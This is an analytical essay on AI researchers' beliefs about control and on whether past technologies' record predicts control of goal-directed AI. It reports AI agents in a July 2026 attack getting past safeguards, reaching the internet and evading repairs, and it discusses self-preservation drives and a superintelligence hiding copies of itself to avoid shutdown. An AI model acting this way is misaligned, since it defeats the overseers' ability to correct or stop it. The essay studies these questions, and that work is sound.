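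## What do AI researchers believe about control, and why do they differ?

AI researchers disagreed about control well before the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. Some compare future AI systems to tools that people direct, as in the argument from past technologies, while others compare them to something that acts for itself. Surveys can show how common each comparison is and which other opinions tend to go with it, but not which comparison is right, because respondents are guessing about systems that nobody has built yet.

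### A tool or an agent?

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts, about a tenth of the 1,090 people Field emailed. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI destroys humanity.) Most of those emailed had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, a sixth worked in industry, and ten were AI safety researchers, most of them from the Cambridge fellowship that also supported Field.

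Field took nine common opinions from 42 interviews with AI experts and asked respondents how much they agreed with each. The table shows the five opinions that matter most for control. The last three columns give average scores, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Share who agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% | 2.6 | 3.1 | 3.5 |
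| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.3 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.6 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 51% | 3.7 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% (78% in Field's summary) | 4.7 | 4.0 | 3.7 |

All three groups lean slightly towards expecting advanced AI to develop drives of its own. They differ much more on whether people can always switch it off. Academics are close to neutral, while the safety researchers firmly disagree that people can. These averages are rough because there were only ten safety researchers.

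Field then calculated how strongly each answer correlated with the others. People who expected AI to remain a tool were also more likely to call the risks overstated, to believe an off switch would work and to want more capable AI soon. Field calls this set of beliefs "AI as a controllable tool". People with the opposing set, "AI as an uncontrollable agent", tend to expect AI to have self-preservation drives and to worry about catastrophe.

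These clusters group opinions, not people, and many respondents hold some opinions from each. If 43% think catastrophic risks are overstated and 77% think researchers should be concerned about them, at least 20% must think both. The two views are compatible. Someone can believe that newspapers exaggerate the danger of bridges collapsing and still want bridge engineers to worry about it.

### What worries researchers most

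*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026), a much larger survey from University College London, found that few researchers worried most about existential risk, meaning catastrophic or irreversible harm from advanced AI. In June and July 2024, the team emailed nearly 100,000 researchers who had published AI papers, and it analysed 4,260 replies. Respondents answered the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" in their own words, and the team sorted the 3,718 answers by hand. Only 3.4% mentioned existential risk. More people named malicious use (10.6%), inappropriate use (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) or job losses (7.1%).

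O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a normal technology, in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense, but the answers don't quite support that. The 3.4% leaves out answers sorted under "alignment and control" (4.0%), "advanced AI" (2.0%) or "disempowerment" (1.0%). One answer could count under as many as three headings, so the four headings together cover between 4% and 10.4% of answers. At the top of that range, these concerns would be about as common as malicious use. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% figure is incomplete.

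The wording of the question matters even more, because it asks people to rank their worries. Asked what worries them most about their house, many homeowners will say damp or the mortgage and few will say fire, yet most have fire insurance. Similarly, a researcher might give AI a 5% chance of permanently escaping human control and still name misinformation as their biggest worry, because it is already happening.

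Surveys that ask for a probability give a very different impression. In 2023, Katja Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts, a research group, asked 2,778 AI researchers to estimate the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. According to Field's summary of the results, about 40% of respondents put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10%.

If 100 researchers all gave extinction a 5% chance but worried more about misinformation, none would name extinction in answer to the open question, yet their median probability would be 5%. If three of the 100 were instead certain of extinction and the other 97 ruled it out, 3% would name it and the median probability would be zero. The London team's result is compatible with a profession like either group.

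Asking for the probability of extinction can prompt an answer from someone who has never thought about it, and who may write 5% because that seems a modest number. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich objects that some of the 2023 questions required respondents to assume that machines would eventually outperform humans at every task, which not all researchers accept. O'Donovan and colleagues add that such surveys present researchers as having special knowledge of the future, and hide how uncertain and varied their views are.

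In their own survey, respondents' worries about AI varied with whether they thought artificial general intelligence (AGI) was inevitable. About half thought it was, though the survey did not define AGI. Of these, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who thought AGI was not inevitable. Hype worried 2% of the first group and 10% of the second.

### Are the unworried uninformed?

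Field suggests that some researchers aren't worried because they don't know the arguments. Only 21% knew the idea of instrumental convergence well or fairly well. (Field's summary says that only 21% had "heard of" it, but the detailed results show that 37% knew at least a little about it.) People who knew such ideas were more sceptical that we can always turn AI off. For example, 15% of those familiar with "scalable oversight", the study of how to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors, thought we can, compared with 41% of the rest.

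Learning the arguments may make people worry, but people who are already worried also have more reason to read about AI safety, and those who find the arguments weak may not bother to learn the vocabulary. Similarly, people who can explain what a "rising sign" is are probably more likely than others to believe in astrology, but this doesn't show that reading more would convince everyone else. Jobs may also explain part of the link between knowing the terms and worrying, since safety researchers need these terms for work and most chose that work because they were concerned.

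A sceptic could also apply the same reasoning to the most concerned respondents. They knew slightly less about standard machine learning, so their concern might come from not knowing how AI systems work.

In any case, the link is weak. The strongest one Field found between knowing one of these ideas and holding one of these beliefs was that people more familiar with instrumental convergence tended to trust the off switch less. That correlation was −0.30, which statistically accounts for about 9% of the variation in people's answers.

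Field also tested whether reading a short passage would change respondents' minds. Each person was randomly given either one of three warnings about advanced technology or a magazine article about AI that didn't mention extinction. Answers moved slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance. This is weak evidence that arguments make no difference, because only 87 people got that far in the survey, about 22 per passage, and each spent only a few minutes reading.

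### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute, an American group that studies how people predict events, brought together 11 people who were very concerned about AI and 11 sceptics for eight weeks in April and May 2023. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the study in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The concerned participants were all specialists. Nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, and two were specialists. Participants read background material, argued online and on video calls, and looked for possible events before 2030 that would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

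At the start of the debate, the median concerned participant gave a 25% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The median sceptic gave 0.10%. By the end, the medians were 20% and 0.12%. Not all of this small change was due to the debate. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three cited the fact that politicians and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously.

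Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so the sceptics' low estimates didn't come from ignorance. But most of the sceptics were not AI researchers, and the organisers had chosen people who disagreed strongly, so the gap was wider than usual. In a broader tournament in 2022, AI experts gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100 and superforecasters gave 0.38%, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024).

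One of the best questions the participants found was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by 2030 that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory. Rosenberg and colleagues describe a sceptic they call Blake, who gave a 0.2% chance of catastrophe, and a concerned participant they call Yael, who gave 22.9%. A yes would raise Yael's estimate to 30.5% and hardly change Blake's, widening the gap between them, while a no would lower Yael's to 19.4%. Averaged over both outcomes, weighted by how likely the pair thought each was, the gap should narrow by about one percentage point, or 5%.

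The two groups largely agreed that powerful AI was coming. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields of mental work, compared with 88% for the median concerned participant. They differed about what would follow. The concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. Many sceptics thought AI might remain more like a tool, with effects similar to the internet's, or that people or other AI systems would keep it under control.

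These forecasts rested on different starting assumptions. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group from the observation that many large mammals died out after humans arrived. Both sides agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. For the sceptics, it was that AI would wipe out a species that had survived for hundreds of thousands of years, while the concerned group thought it was that humans would survive alongside something cleverer.

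The starting point also affected how they calculated the risk. Sceptics tended to list everything that would have to go wrong for a catastrophe to happen. If there are five such things and each has a 30% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the probability of catastrophe is 0.24%. Concerned participants tended to list everything that would have to go right for humanity to survive. If there are five such things and each has a 90% chance, the probability that at least one fails is 41%. The second calculation uses more favourable odds at every step but gives a far worse result, because it is based on the assumption that disaster is the default.

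Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, found a related difference in arguments about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast. They trace the disagreement about existential risk to different premises about whether a complex system's behaviour comes from its design or emerges unplanned. People who think engineers determine what a system does have good reason to compare AI to an airliner.

Rosenberg and colleagues infer that starting assumptions contributed to the gap, though they did not measure how much. They base this partly on ruling out other explanations, such as misunderstanding and different expectations about the next few years. But they assessed the near-term questions one at a time, and several answers together might close more of the gap than any single one. They also say there is no evidence that anyone can forecast technological change well over such long periods, so we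 can't use either group's record on other questions to judge whose starting point is better.

### Views from before July 2026

Researchers gave all these answers before the incidents of mid-2026, and gave most of them in 2023 or 2024, when AI agents could do far less. In Field's survey, 42% agreed that AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about. Some of those who agreed may have changed their minds since.

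The Forecasting Research Institute's later survey, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, covers a panel that answered between 19 May and 10 June 2026, just before the incidents. The median expert gave a 2% chance that an AI-related catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress was slow, and 10% if it was rapid. The superforecasters gave a 70% chance of a smaller disaster, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, by 2050, compared with the experts' 62%. These figures include misuse and accidents, so they don't measure fear of losing control.

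More than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement warning of a real risk that AI will advance faster than people's ability to understand or control it. The number of signatures doesn't show what share of the signers' colleagues agree.

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. The incidents may not have changed opinion much. When Field asked when people should build AGI, 42% said "eventually, but not soon" and 7% said never, a total of 49%. The two surveys asked different questions, so we can't use them to measure a change.

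The 2023 debate gives some reason to doubt that the incidents converted many sceptics. One of its questions was whether a developer would try to disable or destroy one of its own expensive AI systems after it sought power, for example by hacking. OpenAI arguably did this when it locked away the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. The participants' forecasts implied that learning the answer would close only about 2% of the gap between a typical pair of participants. But people aren't very good at predicting what will change their minds. Concerned participants mostly said that new AI policies would hardly affect their estimates, but several lowered them within weeks because politicians had started paying attention.

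## How much of the record carries over to goal-directed AI?

Past technologies are good evidence about AI only if whatever kept them under human control would also work on systems that pursue goals. So a forecaster has to ask why people kept control, as well as how often they did.

### Is "technology" one kind of thing?

In *The "technology" bucket error* (2023), Holly Elmore, who supports a pause in AI development, objects to classing AI as "technology". She borrows the term "bucket error" for the mistake of treating separate things as one. In the original example, a girl learns she has misspelled a word and bursts into tears because she thinks it means she can't be a writer. Elmore thinks people who have decided that technology is good make a similar mistake when they treat the question of AI as already settled.

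Ploughs, hair clips, computer viruses and glucose monitors are all technology, but they have very little in common. Elmore adds that people who list technology's successes often leave out nuclear and chemical weapons, which they class as "weapons" instead. She thinks AI could just as accurately be classed as a weapon or, once it can do what people can, as an "alien mind".

One reader replied that nobody has yet built an AI system of the kind she fears, so nothing justifies a narrower class and forecasters have to use the broad one. But a broad class helps only if its members are alike in the respect that matters. A doctor treating a new infection learns little from the number penicillin has cured until she knows whether bacteria or a virus caused this one.

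Elmore's own labels don't help much either, because most weapons have no more goals than a plough does, and there are no past cases of alien minds to count. But she is right that people should look at the details of AI instead of arguing over its label. The most important detail here is whether a system responds to attempts to control it.

### Two explanations of the same record

One explanation of the record is that institutions and incentives kept technologies under control. Regulators, courts, engineers and customers punished failures until companies fixed them. In their Knight Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same for AI. They predict that market forces will do most to keep it under control, because poorly controlled AI will make too many mistakes to be worth using. They expect more and more human jobs to consist of controlling AI, much as factory work shifted from manual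 labour towards monitoring machines. They don't want a person to approve every action, since that person would either approve actions without checking them or slow the system down so much that it lost to a less safe rival.

The other explanation is that control was possible because the technologies had no goals. Engineers could round the Comet's windows without the metal adapting to defeat the change. *The simple case for AI catastrophe in four steps*, an online essay, argues that AI will probably be different because companies and armies have strong incentives to build agents that seek goals, and those goals are hard to verify. The institutions that dealt with the Comet would then have to deal with systems that adapt to their controls.

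People who accept the no-goals explanation can agree that institutions mattered. Airlines learned faster than chemical companies, partly because they had better ways of investigating accidents. The dispute is over whether good institutions are enough to control a technology, or whether the technology must also be passive.

Suppose a farmer has kept sheep in a field for twenty years without losing one, and has just bought his first goat. The sheep may have stayed because the fence is good, or because sheep don't climb. If he adds another hundred sheep and they stay too, he still won't know whether the fence will hold the goat.

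Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence, gives the same answer. It multiplies the odds of one explanation against another by the probability of the evidence if the first is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. Suppose that on either explanation, a technology without goals has a 95% chance of staying under human direction. Each success then multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.95, or 1, so no number of successes changes them. Failures don't change them either, because 0.05/0.05 is also 1.

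In the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan add automated tools for finding security flaws to the record. They are replying to Derek Thompson, who had argued that AI is fundamentally different because its abilities can surprise even its developers. They answer that these tools have been "superhuman" at finding flaws for years. One kind, the fuzzer, feeds a program many odd inputs to see what breaks it. Anyone could download these tools, and they came to be used mainly for defense, partly because defenders had better access to the systems they were testing.

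This is useful evidence about misuse, the subject of their reply. But a fuzzer doesn't try to evade its operator's control, so its history fits both explanations.

### A worked example

Suppose, using invented figures, that advanced AI has a 4.5% chance of permanently escaping human control if the institutional explanation is right, and a 30% chance if the no-goals explanation is right. Someone who finds the two explanations equally likely should average the two chances, which gives 0.5 × 4.5% + 0.5 × 30%, or about 17%.

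The 4.5% matches the probability of catastrophe that the Jeffreys prior gives for the next technology after ten without one. An optimist might lower this to 0.5% by counting about a hundred individual inventions instead of ten categories. The table shows the difference.

| Weight on institutions | Weight on no goals | Total risk, using 4.5% | Total risk, using 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 7% | 3% |
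| 50% | 50% | 17% | 15% |
| 10% | 90% | 27% | 27% |

With equal weights, cutting the first figure to a ninth lowers the total by only two percentage points. Even if the first figure fell to zero, the total would still be 15%, because the other term wouldn't change. Counting more inventions lowers the risk estimate mainly for people who are already confident in institutions. For someone who is 90% confident in them, the estimate would fall by about half.

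Evidence about which explanation is right can make much more difference. Suppose researchers find evidence that is three times as likely if institutions explain the record as it is if the lack of goals does. Someone who began with equal weights would then give 75% to institutions and 25% to the lack of goals, and the total would fall from 17% to 11%. If the evidence is instead three times as likely on the no-goals explanation, the total rises to 24%. To get the total below 5% while keeping the original 4.5% and 30%, someone would have to be about 98% sure that institutions explain the record.

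The result also depends heavily on the 30% figure, which we can't check by counting technologies without goals. Someone who thinks institutions would cope nearly as well with goal-directed systems might put it at 6%. Equal weights would then give about 5%, and it would hardly matter which explanation was correct. If the figure were 80%, equal weights would give 42%.

Narayanan and Kapoor would object to using such a sum to make policy. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and further research could show this. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until better measurements resolved the question. The sum above expresses a similar uncertainty, since one explanation may be wrong. But 2% was the right figure for the astronomers to use until they had those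 measurements. The AI Futures Project similarly argues that people who are very uncertain about a danger shouldn't act as if they were certain of safety.

### What could shift the weights

Better evidence comes from things that respond to people's attempts to control them. The evidence from domestic animals favours the institutional explanation, because people have controlled them for thousands of years even though they have goals. However, these animals are all less clever than people. The evidence from bacteria favours the no-goals explanation, or a broader version of it, because bacteria have evolved resistance to one drug after another. This shows that a target can defeat safeguards by adapting, even if it has no goals. AI agents are the closest match, and the evidence from them also favours the no-goals explanation, because in July 2026 they found new routes round OpenAI's repairs within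 three days.

The July attack should change the weight we give each explanation less than it may seem to. If institutions explain the record, we should still expect early failures, since airlines and boiler makers had plenty before anyone made planes and boilers safer. OpenAI had also neglected ordinary precautions, so its failure shows little about how well agents would do against good precautions.

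What happens after the repairs will be better evidence. It will favour the institutional explanation if agents break out less often per task as they become more capable, and the other explanation if each repair works only until the next model arrives. The second escape, in September, is a bad sign, but a single repeat is weak evidence of a pattern.

### Is "AI is different" special pleading?

In *But AI is Different*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, AgentMa (2026) accuses people who fear an AI catastrophe of special pleading, which means claiming an exception to a general rule without a good reason. AgentMa argues that their case rests on the premise that AI is different, and that they use this premise to dismiss any evidence against it.

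When sceptics say that rulers and slave owners controlled coerced populations for millennia, people worried about AI reply that slaves had broadly human goals and limited power. They answer the claim that a shortage of computing power is holding back AI self-improvement by saying that a cleverer system would find a way round it. AgentMa calls this second kind of reply "capability-as-universal-solvent", because it assumes that enough intelligence can overcome any obstacle. Evidence about today's systems never seems to count, because the feared system is always one that nobody has built. AgentMa thinks this is why well-informed people with the same facts can put the risk anywhere from 1% to 50%.

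The slavery example is less reassuring than AgentMa suggests. Enslaved people escaped throughout that history, and in Haiti they overthrew their masters.

AgentMa also argues that philosophical arguments of this sort have a poor forecasting record. Historians have full archives and still disagree about what ended slavery, so people reasoning from first principles about an unprecedented machine should expect to do worse. Luci, a self-described autonomous AI agent commenting on the Substack version of *But AI is Different*, points out that this applies to both sides. If the future is that hard to predict, people can't confidently group AI with past technologies or set it apart from them. They should therefore be very uncertain, which is a reason for caution when the stakes are so uneven. The argument is a good one, even though Luci admitted to having a stake in the question.

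Special pleading is still a danger, because anyone can find some difference between a new case and the old ones. A difference should count as evidence only if someone stated it beforehand, there is a mechanism behind it, and it predicts something observable.

The early warnings about Covid passed this test. Health officials had stopped SARS in 2003 largely by isolating people who were ill, and in early 2020 it was reasonable to hope that this would work again. But some doctors warned that people could pass on the new virus before they felt ill. This mechanism led to a clear and correct prediction that isolating the sick would not be enough.

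The claim that goal-directed systems will try to get round safeguards also passes. Omohundro set out a version of it in 2008, long before there were capable AI agents. The mechanism is simple, because getting past a safeguard helps with almost any task that the safeguard blocks. The claim predicts that capable agents will sometimes get past safeguards against their operators' wishes, as some did in July 2026.

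AgentMa's example of self-improvement turned out to be testable as well. AgentMa wrote in May 2026 that current systems showed no sign of it. By November, METR thought that Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. A sceptic could reasonably worry more after reading that, and a worried person could have worried a little less if METR had found the models nowhere near the threshold.

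AgentMa's charge is fairer against the stronger claim that a superintelligent system would defeat every safeguard people could devise. Nobody can check that claim in advance, and its defenders can always imagine a slightly cleverer system. In the worked example, the evidence about agents is a reason to put more weight on the no-goals explanation, but it doesn't show whether the risk under that explanation is 30% or 90%.

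### Is "AI is normal" any easier to test?

Narayanan and Kapoor stated their view in April 2025, before most of the relevant evidence was available, and gave mechanisms for it. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. In their view, chance limits how well anyone can do at these tasks, and people are already close to that limit. The prediction about persuasion matters for control because operators would find it much harder to contain a system that could talk them into anything.

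The AI Futures Project sees no reason why forecasting ability should be limited to the human level. Researchers have identified superforecasters, and others have found better ways to combine many people's forecasts, since 1980, when professional pundits might have seemed the best possible forecasters. By spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that language models forecast better than the median member of the public but worse than superforecasters. It projected that they would catch up with superforecasters in mid-2027.

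Persuasion is harder to test ethically. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that in one set of experiments, the most a persuaded person could lose was a £20 bonus, which went to charity, an amount many people give without being persuaded.

Another of their predictions bears more closely on human direction. They imagine a robot, told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible, that ignores traffic laws or tries to steal the paperclips. They expected such behaviour to lead to "immediate shutdown and redesign", long before anyone trusted the system with important decisions. OpenAI did eventually lock away its model and change its training, but not immediately, since staff had seen in May that agents were reaching the internet.

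Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, suggests five signs that AI might be leaving the pattern of earlier technologies:

- Simple trends stop predicting how well AI systems perform.
- Systems improve their own training without human oversight.
- Harm grows faster than audits and incident reports can reduce it.
- Computing power, energy and data stop limiting progress.
- Change overwhelms labour markets, schools and the law within months, when they need years to adapt.

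The third sign is the most relevant to loss of control. These signs are useful because people can check them, though Makrehchi doesn't say how large a change would count.

Makrehchi's historical argument is weaker. It holds that no past upheaval was a complete break, because institutions eventually absorbed all of them. One example is the Columbian Exchange, the movement of people, crops, animals and diseases between the Americas and the rest of the world after 1492. States and markets adapted to it, but the diseases and conquests that came with it killed most of the indigenous population of the Americas. Institutions can therefore absorb a change that is a catastrophe for most of the people it reaches.

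The word "normal" can also cover too much. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an interview in which Narayanan seemed to foresee chief executives leaving most or all of their big decisions to AI. If that still counts as normal technology, it is hard to think of anything that wouldn't, and the claim that AI is normal becomes as hard to disprove as the one AgentMa attacks. To their credit, Kapoor and Narayanan admitted after the July attack that they had been wrong about how careful companies would be.

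### How many chances will people get?

Optimists often argue that people will have many chances to stop a dangerous AI system. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out this argument step by step for superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds people in nearly every kind of thinking. Before such a system could destroy humanity, the argument goes, people would have to build it, give up control of the resources it needs, automate the whole economy, let it get terrible weapons and fail to turn it off. They could intervene at any of these points.

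The psychologist Steven Pinker's answer to the threat of an all-powerful doomsday computer was "don't build one." Blake Richards and his co-authors argued in 2023 that a superintelligence would need people to supply its energy and computer chips, and so would want to preserve them. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice an AI wiping them out and turn off the computers. By 2023 he was warning of existential risk, mainly from people misusing AI.

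Richards's point gives an AI system a reason to keep people alive but not to obey them, just as a farmer needs his sheep but still controls them.

Swoboda and colleagues doubt that people could do much once a superintelligence existed. They argue that it could make money on financial markets, hack into other systems, and hide copies of itself in many places before anyone tried to switch it off. Much of this follows from how they define superintelligence, so AgentMa's complaint about universal solvents applies here. Real systems may be very good at some things and poor at others. A system that excels at hacking might still need a particular data centre to run, and an off switch could work well against it.

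They see more promise in stopping before anyone builds a superintelligence, but developers would have to recognise the danger in time and agree to stop. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, called for a six-month pause in the largest AI experiments, and none of the leading labs joined. OpenAI's two pauses in 2026 show that a company will stop for a week or two when it is worried enough, but they are poor evidence that rival companies would stop together for months.

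Kapoor and Narayanan also doubt that governments could keep dangerous models from spreading. The Knight Institute follow-up points out that countries trying to limit nuclear weapons can control enriched uranium, whereas AI has no such bottleneck and rivals can catch up within months. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather help hospitals, power grids and small businesses withstand attacks. Such defenses would add some chances to limit the damage, but the lack of a bottleneck suggests that "don't build one" will be hard to enforce.

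A more basic weakness is that the argument shows only that people could intervene, not that they would. OpenAI had three clear chances to stop its agents before the attack on Hugging Face, but the testing continued after each one.

Many checkpoints also help less if people could miss them all for the same reason. Suppose there are five, and people have an 80% chance of acting at each. If the chances are independent, people will miss all five once in 3,125 times. But if there is a 10% chance that the danger will look harmless at every checkpoint, the risk of missing them all is at least 10%.

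### Does trial and error still work?

Aviation became safe through trial and error because its failures were local, visible and survivable, and their causes stayed the same while people studied them. AI meets some of these conditions better than others.

Most known failures of AI agents have been fairly local. But one company can supply the same model to millions of customers, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that an agent controlling almost every consumer device could cause catastrophic loss of data. A company can shut down every copy of a model running on its own machines, which makes AI easier to contain than a computer worm in that respect. But it can't shut down copies of an open-weight model that other people have downloaded and run themselves.

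Companies can learn from each other's AI failures only if they hear about them, and disclosure is patchy. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* warns that even Europe's rules on reporting AI incidents have important limits. As examples of the risk, it gives two incidents that came to light later than the Hugging Face attack: one in May 2026 involving RubyGems, a public library of code, and a breach of an Australian government health portal in June.

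The causes of failure in AI change quickly. Unlike aircraft makers, AI companies may replace a model within months, and a repair that worked on the old model may not work on the new one. *The simple case for AI catastrophe in four steps* predicts that alignment methods will become more brittle as models learn to recognise tests and encounter situations unlike those in their training. Narayanan and Kapoor, by contrast, regard deception as an engineering problem, partly because developers can use other AI systems to detect it.

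People have survived every AI failure so far. Swoboda and colleagues warn that with superintelligence, humanity would probably get only one chance to respond correctly. The AI Futures Project doubts that ordinary control methods will be enough once AI exceeds human level, and it compares computer security with spying. A good password will keep out most criminals, but a determined foreign intelligence service will find another way in. Spy agencies therefore also try to ensure that their own staff are loyal, which is the equivalent of alignment in AI.

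Kapoor and Narayanan hope people will learn from small failures, but that also requires the small failures to resemble the large ones. The agents in the Hugging Face attack mostly weren't hiding from people, so repairs made after it may not work against agents that do hide.
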